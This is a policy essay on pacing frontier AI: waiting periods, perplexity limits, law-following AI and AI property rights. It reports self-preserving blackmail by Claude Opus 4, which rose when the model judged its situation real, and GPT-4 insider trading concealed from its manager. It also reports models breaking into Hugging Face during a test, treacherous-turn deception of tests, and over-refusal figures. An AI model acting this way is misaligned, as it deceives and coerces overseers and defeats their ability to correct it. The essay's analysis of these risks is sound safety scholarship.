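Amodei set out the position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that he was worried that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a group of AI agents had gone beyond their task during a test. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with authoritarian governments. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could considerably reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

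Part 2, published on 30 November, is an outline of what Congress should require. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) fill in the five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
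2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for national-security risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, on a pattern similar to bank supervision.
4. A new, more capable model could not help to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. An agency could extend the wait.
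5. The authorities could halt the training or use of a highly capable model that fell short of safety standards.

The power to halt matters most, because assessments and evaluators produce only information. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. Its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed followed six months later. The outside check worked rather well, but METR could only publish its objection.

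In June, Amodei already wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. The November outline extends this power to training and internal use. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. He doesn't want to rely on voluntary compliance because one careless company can endanger the public even if every other is careful, which is why aviation and medicine have regulators.

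A waiting period suits a slow government better than a halt does. A halt works only if somebody notices a problem and acts, whereas a waiting period applies automatically and gives an agency time to read a report even if that takes two months. Given Amodei's own worry about the speed of political institutions, the waiting period may be the best feature of the plan.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

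OpenAI published its own two principles the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The other would let developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the test for the first threshold, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

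OpenAI's proposal is closer than Amodei's outline to what the induction requires, because it would limit the capability gap itself. A waiting period only controls when a step happens.

The statement, however, gives no number for the limit, names no one to enforce it, and sets no penalty for crossing it. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. It ends by calling its position a "commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", so for now it is a voluntary commitment that OpenAI hopes others will share. Of the conditions for enforcement, it partly meets the need for a standard and meets none of the others.

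### Perplexity as a yardstick

One candidate for the missing measurement is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next:

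perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Dejan's *Perplexity* explains the result as the effective number of equally likely choices the model has at each step.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual in this field, it would be about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

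OpenAI measures its models on a snapshot of company code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the published scores. The range in its last row is Pachocki's forecast, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

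| Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further new abilities, which nobody can yet name |

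Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top. GPT-4 largely saturated the tests used for GPT-3, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also stays meaningful if AI does most of the research, which matters because he thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in training methods as soon as 2027. A compute limit would not account for these advances, since a better method produces a stronger model with the same number of operations. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, so an inspector would not have to wait for a finished system.

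Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date either.

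The measure has faults, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Scores from different companies usually aren't comparable, partly because each company cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose another model gives the text in the example the same overall probability as the weaker model, 1/256, but cuts it into eight tokens. Its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, so it scores as well as the better model even though it predicts the text no better than the weaker one. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

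Microsoft avoided this difficulty because it splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte in future, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. The score would then no longer depend on how the text is split, but it would still depend on which text is chosen, since a model trained mostly on code will do well on code. Companies usually want a good score, but one that wanted to stay under a legal limit would gain from a bad score, so someone else would have to choose the test and keep it secret.

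A more damaging fault is that longer reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The progress in between came almost entirely from reasoning and other work done after pretraining, the initial stage of training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

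Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the GPT-3 generation beat people at this task. Those models exceeded people by that measure without becoming hard to control.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest score that a model could reach. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that near this floor "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". Evenly spaced limits would therefore not produce even steps in intelligence. He also says that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, which is a serious admission for a plan that depends on small steps. Perplexity could still signal that a model is unusually strong and needs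 a closer look, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

### What a waiting period limits

The effect of a waiting period is easier to calculate. Suppose a company finishes training a model today and may not use it to help build a successor for w days. It can't finish a successor that this model helped to build until at least w days have passed, and the one after that needs at least another w days. However fast AI does research, a year has room for at most

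365 / w

successive generations. That is about 26 for a wait of 14 days, 6 for 60 days and 4 for 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 that its chief executive wants Congress to require, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out. A company could still finish more models than this by running several projects side by side. The formula counts only generations in a chain, each helping to build the next.

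Real development also takes time after the wait is over. If a company needs b more days to build the successor, it can complete about 365 / (w + b) generations a year. The values of b in this table are invented:

| Wait | Generations a year if building takes 45 days | If AI cuts building to 10 days | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 36.5 | None |
| 14 days | 6.2 | 15.2 | 26 |
| 60 days | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6 |
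| 90 days | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4 |

Faster research makes the generations come four and a half times as often without a wait, but adds only one generation a year with a 90-day wait. So the rule slows development relatively little while people do most of the work and much more as AI takes over the work, which is roughly when Amodei wants development to slow.

But a waiting period doesn't limit the size of each step. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, four generations would multiply capability by 16. If each were 10% more capable, 26 generations would multiply it by only about 12. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. A company that can take only four steps a year also has a reason to make each one larger, while the argument for stages requires small steps.

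Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is slightly inexact, because control rods absorb neutrons and so reduce how much the reaction grows in each generation, while a waiting period lengthens the time between generations, as a reactor's delayed neutrons do. Engineers rely on both, and a waiting period also needs to be combined with another measure, such as a cap on how much more capable one model may be than the last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability, which would include such a cap.

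Recent progress shows how quickly a fixed wait can become too short. METR estimated in November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 90 days as it used to make in 171 days (135 to 252 across the interval). A regulator who chose 90 days because it once covered a modest amount of progress would now be allowing almost twice as much, which is a good reason to let an agency extend the wait.

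The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the assessment, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since overall progress only doubled, either the employees overestimated the help or most of it went into work that wasn't limiting the company's progress.

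### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often release a model gradually, first to a few customers and later to everyone. This helps against misuse, but it doesn't address what the model does before the first customer gets it. For example, the three unreleased models in METR's evidence, which finished training between July and October 2026, were helping to speed up Anthropic's research. A model in internal use can also attack other computers or be stolen.

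Amodei's outline addresses this directly by requiring risk assessments before internal use and keeping new models away from capabilities research. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has itself postponed the internal use of one frontier model. The length of the wait would matter a great deal. Those three models seem to have arrived a month or two apart. If each helped to build the next, Anthropic's 14 days would have fitted easily into the gaps between them, but 60 days would have taken up most or all of each gap.

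Such a rule still needs careful drafting. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so almost every project at the company involves a model. Inspectors would have to decide which projects count as improving future models. Safety work is exempt, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. A company might let a new model teach an older one, which could then do the forbidden research. The company might also put off finishing a model's training indefinitely and use an intermediate version in the meantime.

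The trigger is another weak point. In Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei applies the wait to frontier models with significantly higher capabilities. A company could avoid it by producing a series of models, none significantly better than the one before. A lawyer could close each of these gaps, for instance by writing the rule to compare every model with the last one that completed a wait. Inspectors would then need access to the company's internal records, because nobody outside the company could see a breach.

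### The treacherous turn

Even perfect compliance would leave the hardest objection to advancing in stages unanswered. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a developer that keeps an AI in a closed environment and gives it more freedom as its record of good behaviour grows. An AI with aims that its makers would reject also has a reason to behave well, because people would change it or switch it off if it revealed those aims while it was weak. If it cooperates until nobody can stop it, it can then pursue them freely. Bostrom called this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". A staged plan may be especially vulnerable to this because it rewards good behaviour with more power.

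Some arithmetic shows how little a clean record may be worth. Let q be the probability, before any tests, that a model has dangerous aims, and s the chance that such a model gives itself away in any one test. Assume that safe models always pass and that the tests are independent. After n passes, the probability that the model is dangerous is

q(1 − s)ⁿ / [q(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − q)].

If q is 10% and s is 2%, 100 passes reduce the probability to about 1.5%. If a more capable model gives itself away in only one test in a thousand, 100 passes reduce the probability only to 9.1%. If the model always recognises a test, the probability stays at 10% however many tests people run. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them and current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. Both changes would reduce s as the stakes rise.

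Bostrom also described a case without deceit. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may at first find that it can do so only by being helpful. Once it is clever enough, it may discover that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal never changed, and searching the weaker AI for hidden plans would have found none because it hadn't thought of this one yet.

Defenders of staged development reply that dangerous models might act too early and fail. Skill at deception also presumably grows gradually, so models should go through a period when they deceive badly enough for people to catch them. The break-ins of 2026 show that current models sometimes break rules in ways people discover. These replies assume that models with bad aims misjudge their own strength and that developers fix the cause of the misbehaviour. If a developer only trains a model until the misbehaviour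 is no longer visible, the result may be a model that hides it better.

Small steps are meant to help because a model only slightly stronger than its predecessor should not be able to go from harmless to unstoppable. That holds if the steps are small in the abilities that matter, such as planning and deception. Pachocki's account of mathematics gives some reason to doubt that they will be, since he says his models began to solve long-standing problems one after another after a single upgrade. If the ability to deceive people improved that suddenly, models could go from having no such ability to being skilled at it in one generation, without a clumsy stage in between. The argument for small steps also assumes that the predecessor is safe, which is part of what the tests were supposed to establish.

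Developers might look inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. This would catch a model that is pretending, if inspection methods keep up with the models' capabilities. It would be less useful against the AI with the electrodes, because that AI has no plan to hide until it thinks of using them.

A company could instead disregard the model's aims and give it so little access that even a hostile model could do no serious harm. That seems feasible for a model not much more capable than its guards. It becomes harder as customers and employees want the model to do more, since the company makes money by letting it act.

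OpenAI's idea of a limit relative to people suggests the most robust reply: stop before a treacherous turn could succeed. An AI waiting until it is strong enough to escape control would keep waiting if people never built one that strong. Regulators could enforce such a limit without knowing the AI's intentions, but they would have to know roughly how much capability is too much and stay well below it. That is difficult, though probably less so than proving that a superintelligence is sincere. But if tests of good behaviour can never justify going past a certain point, the stages end there, and anyone who accepts this reply holds a position quite close to that of people who want a ban.

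### Objections from both sides

Many critics think the plan is too weak even by its own standards. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the waiting periods too short and says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The calculation above partly supports him. A wait of 60 to 90 days caps the number of generations, but each could still bring a very large jump.

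Mowshowitz doubts the premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei objects to a pause only because China might not join, better verification might change his mind. If he would still object even if China joined, he disagrees with the critics about the danger itself.

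Greg Casar, the congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei's essay that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better". Amodei wants laws too, so they differ over what those laws should require. Regulators could turn Amodei's power to stop into a ban by using it every time, but they would have to make that decision repeatedly, each time against a company with a finished or half-finished product and a lot of money at stake. Congress would have to decide on a ban only once. Casar's approach is safer if superintelligence is as dangerous as he thinks, but the staged approach leaves more room to discover that it isn't.

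Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will push hard for its own proposal. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. He predicts that Amodei won't keep his new promise to make his five principles one of his top priorities.

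Others fear that the plan would favor the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that it would let laboratories with large legal teams write the rules and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

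The rules differ in whether they would entrench the leaders. The waiting period mostly restrains whoever has the newest and strongest model, so it should help rivals catch up. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that lead over China, which is why Amodei would combine the rules with export controls on chips. A company could still work with its older models during the wait.

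Testing, security and audits probably favour the leaders, because a large company can spread the cost over far more revenue. Amodei added to the suspicion in his September essay by saying he wanted the government to eventually exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety standards. Competitors who agree to slow down together look a lot like a cartel, even if their reasons are good. If an agency set the pace, the companies would have less need to agree on one themselves.

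But the agency could also fail. Le Pogam worries that officials might shut out new competitors, while Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that officials might endorse dangerous companies. An agency that relied on the leading developers for its data and expertise could do both.

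## The case for building systems that obey the law themselves

Bans and staged development both restrain the people who build AI. Some legal scholars would also restrain the system itself, by having developers build it to obey the law. Like the critics, they doubt that punishment would work on a system that people may be unable to switch off. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that developers have little reason to build in penalties that would lose them business. A system that obeyed the law without the threat of punishment would avoid both problems.

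### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal. It concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including many crimes. It proposes that the law place duties directly on such agents and require developers to build agents that fulfil those duties.

A legal person, such as an adult or a company, has both rights and duties. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that these don't always go together, since a small child has many rights and few duties. An AI agent could be the reverse, what they call a "legal actor". The law would attribute actions to the agent itself and judge them against its duties, whether or not it had any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, gives a similar example from Spain, where an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax without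 being a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that slavery is a terrible precedent, since it left people with legal duties and no rights. They reject it as a model, but accept that people may find it hard to keep withholding rights from agents once those agents matter to the economy.

Giving AI agents legal duties would be useful even if nobody could punish the agents. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was legally wrong. To apply this rule to an AI agent's owner, a court would first have to find that the agent had breached a duty.

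Many crimes also require intent, and it is controversial whether an AI can intend anything. Courts could look for a functional equivalent of intent, or ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that laws in California and New York already use the second approach. When these laws describe the risks of frontier models, they refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

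The proposal is narrower than the name "law-following AI" suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they might let an agent take some legal risks. They leave open which other laws an agent should follow and how strictly. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not report a consensus.

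Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating statutes into code. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4 translate four legal statements this way, and three of the results ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have agents read the law in ordinary language, as lawyers do. They cite LegalBench, a test on which GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, although language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an agent can now look up rules it doesn't recall. The difficulty with a superintelligence is getting it to care about obeying the law, since it would presumably know the law better than any judge.

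### Refusing an unlawful order

An AI agent that is loyal to its user may still break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it serves its user faithfully and treats the law only as a risk to manage. A henchman will often obey the law, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it will break the law whenever the expected gain to its user exceeds the expected penalty, like the offender in Becker's model of deterrence.

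An AI agent might also be a more effective criminal than a person. It wouldn't testify against its boss in return for a lighter sentence, and someone could erase its memory. It might hide the crime from its user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy market for AI henchmen, because every legal limit on an agent restricts what it can do for its user. If they are right, competition between developers won't produce law-abiding agents by itself.

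In their most powerful example, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse the order, and a president could not count on all of them to ignore that duty. The president might be immune from prosecution, on a disputed reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The threat of punishment would then deter neither her nor the agents, so her opponent's life would depend on the agents refusing.

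O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore argue that before AI agents receive any government power, someone should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed to break it. The longer article would extend this requirement to other high-stakes uses. In many ordinary settings, it relies instead on fines and lawsuits against people who make or use agents that would break the law on instruction.

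### Avoiding punishment and accepting the law

Philosophers of law have long disagreed about why people obey it. In the nineteenth century, John Austin described laws as commands backed by threats. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone trying to understand the law to view it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart argued that these accounts missed the "internal point of view" that people take in a working legal system, where they use the rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. Someone with this point of view waits at a red light on an empty road because the light is red, even if there is no camera to catch them.

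Kolt would like AI agents to resemble the second driver. Such an agent would obey the law even when nobody was watching, and it might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. He cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI given all the world's laws and financial data and the goal of "maximum profit legally". It would find loopholes, including some that people could never understand or even notice. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it would be breaking no law.

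Safety depends mainly on whether a machine follows a rule even when it could profitably get away with breaking it. Whether the machine can accept the rule as a person does matters much less. Kolt admits that nobody knows how to train machines to do this reliably. Developers still struggle to make agents follow their users' instructions, and agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a metric without doing what it was meant to measure.

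Kolt and colleagues broaden the idea into a research field they call legal alignment. Besides obeying laws, an AI could use lawyers' methods to interpret its own instructions. For example, if its developer has told it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask anonymous social media accounts, it could consider how similar cases were decided and the purpose of the instruction. An AI assistant could also follow a trustee's duties to stay within its authority and avoid conflicts of interest.

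They choose law over values written by a company mainly because law is more legitimate. In democracies, legislatures make laws in public and voters can get them changed. But Kolt and colleagues call the law only a "lower bound" on good behaviour, since it permits many harmful things. This limit matters for superintelligence because a very capable system could legally gain enormous power by buying companies, lobbying officials and persuading voters.

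O'Keefe first proposed the idea in 2022, in *Law-Following AI 1*. A commenter objected that it was redundant, because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. His reply makes sense if obedience to law is a second safeguard, in case developers fail to capture what people want. But developers would probably use the same training methods to make an AI obey the law and follow human preferences, so both safeguards could fail together.

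### How agents behave when breaking the law pays

The best-known experiment, now old, comes from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). GPT-4 ran a simulated stock portfolio for a company that was doing badly and whose management was pressing for results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip about three-quarters of the time. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager in about 90% of its reports.

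Telling GPT-4 not to do anything illegal made the trade less common, but even a specific ban on insider trading didn't eliminate it. GPT-4 also became less willing to trade as the risk of discovery rose relative to the profit. A henchman would behave the same way, but an experiment with one model and one scenario can't show that GPT-4 had a settled attitude to the law.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested whether models would commit a crime for their own benefit. In one scenario, an AI with access to a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail by more than half but didn't stop it. The scenario deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% rate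 is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the blackmail that continued despite the instructions shows that a model may disobey a plain prohibition when it has a strong reason to.

Kolt's laboratory has built newer tests covering areas including insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright. He reports that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes improves compliance, but gives no figures. Kolt and colleagues describe such testing as a young field. Most existing tests measure how well a model can do legal work, not whether it obeys the law while doing other tasks.

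AI companies' guidelines for how their models should behave differ in how they treat the law. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from engaging in illegal activity, including "directly taking illegal actions". Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, told the model to prefer answers with the least connection to illegal activity. Kolt notes that obeying the law isn't among the "hard constraints" listed in the revised constitution of January 2026. Amodei has said that every AI model could in principle be required to have a constitution that opens with a "special section that takes precedence", and Kolt suggests that this section could be the law.

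A written rule is weak evidence of what a model will or won't do. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which would be a crime if a person did it. However, a model under test may not have the same instructions as a released product. Another difficulty is that models refuse some requests they should answer. By OpenAI's own figures from early 2025, GPT-4.5 refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused, but answered only 71% to 85% of those it should have answered. A developer that made its model stricter could find that customers no longer wanted it.

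### Giving an AI something to lose

Anyone who doubts that training can produce real respect for law could instead try to make incentives work on an AI. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein take this approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, as companies already can. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether an AI can suffer.

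Salib and Goldstein start with an AI that has no rights and has aims people dislike. People have a reason to switch it off, so it has a reason to strike first, which gives people even more reason to act quickly. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. They think that giving the AI only a right not to be harmed would change little. Rights to make contracts and own property could change more, because they allow a long series of small trades in which each side risks little at a time. Each side would then have future income to protect, much as trade gives countries a reason to stay at peace. If an AI owned property, a court would also be able to take it.

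A simple condition shows when such a peace would hold. Let T be everything the AI expects to gain from trading with people over the years, W the value to it of seizing control, and r the chance that an attempt would succeed. If failure would leave the AI with nothing, peace pays only while

T > r × W.

Suppose owning everything (W) is worth 1,000 to the AI and trade (T) is worth 200. The AI does better by keeping the peace as long as an attempt to take everything has less than a 20% chance of success. If the AI becomes strong enough to have a 90% chance, trade would have to be worth more than 900, nearly as much as owning everything, for peace to remain the better choice.

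Trade may also become less valuable to the AI as it improves. It can still gain from trade even if it is better than people at everything. Suppose it can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The AI gives up ten reports for each room it cleans, so it gains if a person will clean one in exchange for fewer than ten. But people also use land and electricity. If the AI could use the resources that support that person to run copies of itself that did far more work, it would gain more by taking the resources than by trading, so the gains from trade wouldn't protect the person.

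The rights could make an attack more likely to succeed, because an AI that can own things can buy chips and hire people. Kolt worries that AI systems with broad rights might also reshape the law to suit goals hostile to people, and compares them to corporations, which have sometimes done this. The bargain is also weak while people are much stronger than AIs, because people could break their contracts with an AI and lose little. It therefore seems most useful when neither side could easily defeat the other, and least useful against a superintelligence.

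### Which law, and whose reading of it

Even if developers could train an AI to really obey the law, they would still have to decide which laws it should obey. A company in California might run an agent on servers in Ireland for a customer in India, and the agent might harm someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues would have the agent work out which country's law applies, using the rules courts already follow in such conflicts. Alternatively, the agent could usually follow the strictest of the four countries' laws, but that fails when one country requires it to hand over data that another forbids it to disclose.

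Unjust laws are a harder case. Kolt and colleagues say that an AI clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less sure about, for example, a tax that harms a minority with no political power. An AI that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, which is much of the reason to use law as a standard. They suggest international human rights as a possible backstop. But someone would have to decide when those rights override a national law, and the company that trained the AI would be well placed to make that decision quietly. Letting an AI refuse to take part in an injustice, but not act on its own to stop one, would help because refusing gives it much less power than intervening.

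Strict obedience also has drawbacks. Legislators write laws expecting the police to overlook some breaches, and few people want a self-driving car to keep to the speed limit on the way to an emergency room.

An AI might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues reply that the law already has tools against this. Judges reject absurd readings of statutes, and professional rules forbid lawyers from bringing frivolous claims. Developers could train an AI to respect similar limits. But human lawyers exploit loopholes every day despite these limits, and a more capable system should be able to find more of them.

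Actions can cause harm without breaking the wording or the purpose of any law. An agent does nothing wrong by moving its user's savings out of a shaky bank, but a million agents doing so in the same second could destroy the bank. Kolt counters that the law has dealt with superhuman actors, namely companies and governments, for centuries. He calls its record "mixed", which is fair. Legislators have also had much longer to learn about companies than about AI.

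AI systems are also starting to help write the law. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law, written by ChatGPT, about water meters. Five Anthropic employees and several Claude models wrote the current constitution for Claude, and the models wrote the first drafts of many passages. Kolt sees a danger of circularity, since an AI that helps draft rules, for example on cryptocurrency, could make them lenient towards itself. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving the important decisions to people. That would help while legislators can understand the drafts, but people have little control over what a law does if they vote on a text that nobody can follow.

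### Telling obedience from caution

The most serious objection is that someone has to verify that the obedience is real. A henchman that expects to get caught will also obey the law, so a clean test record is weak evidence of real obedience, just as it is weak evidence against Bostrom's treacherous turn. Hernandez Delgado calls such obedience "performative compliance". Lynch and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

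This complicates the plan to admit only law-following agents to government work, because an official would have to certify a disposition that tests may not reveal. Kolt suggests having advanced AI systems evaluate one another, but then someone has to establish that the evaluators are honest. Whether weaker checkers can do this is a technical question that the law can't settle.

Kolt also suggests that governments could require companies to make obedience to law more explicit in their models' constitutions. An inspector could enforce that by reading the constitution and checking that the company trains its models on it. The inspector wouldn't need to understand the model, but would learn only what the company had tried to teach it.

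## The case for relying on existing law and company self-control

Bans, waiting periods and law-abiding models would all be new, and many people in government and industry doubt they are needed. Some expect the kinds of control that already work for other technologies to work for AI too. Others accept that AI could be dangerous, but would rather have companies police themselves, backed by courts and consumer-protection agencies, than have Congress write new rules.

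### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case for ordinary controls in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They think people who talk about superintelligence confuse capability with power, the ability to change the world. Modern people have much the same brains as ancient people but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI can be one of those tools. A very capable system still has little power if nobody gives it access to a bank account, a laboratory or another computer.

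If that is right, overseers can control a system they don't fully understand. Engineers already give a program only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and cut it off automatically when something looks wrong. A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall too fast, even if nobody knows why. This argument is a good answer to the comparison with Stockfish, whose unpredictable moves are harmless because it can only play chess.

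Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the capability gap to stay modest in some fields that matter for gaining power. Elections are hard to forecast mainly because the world is unpredictable, so they doubt that AI will forecast them much better than trained people with good tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

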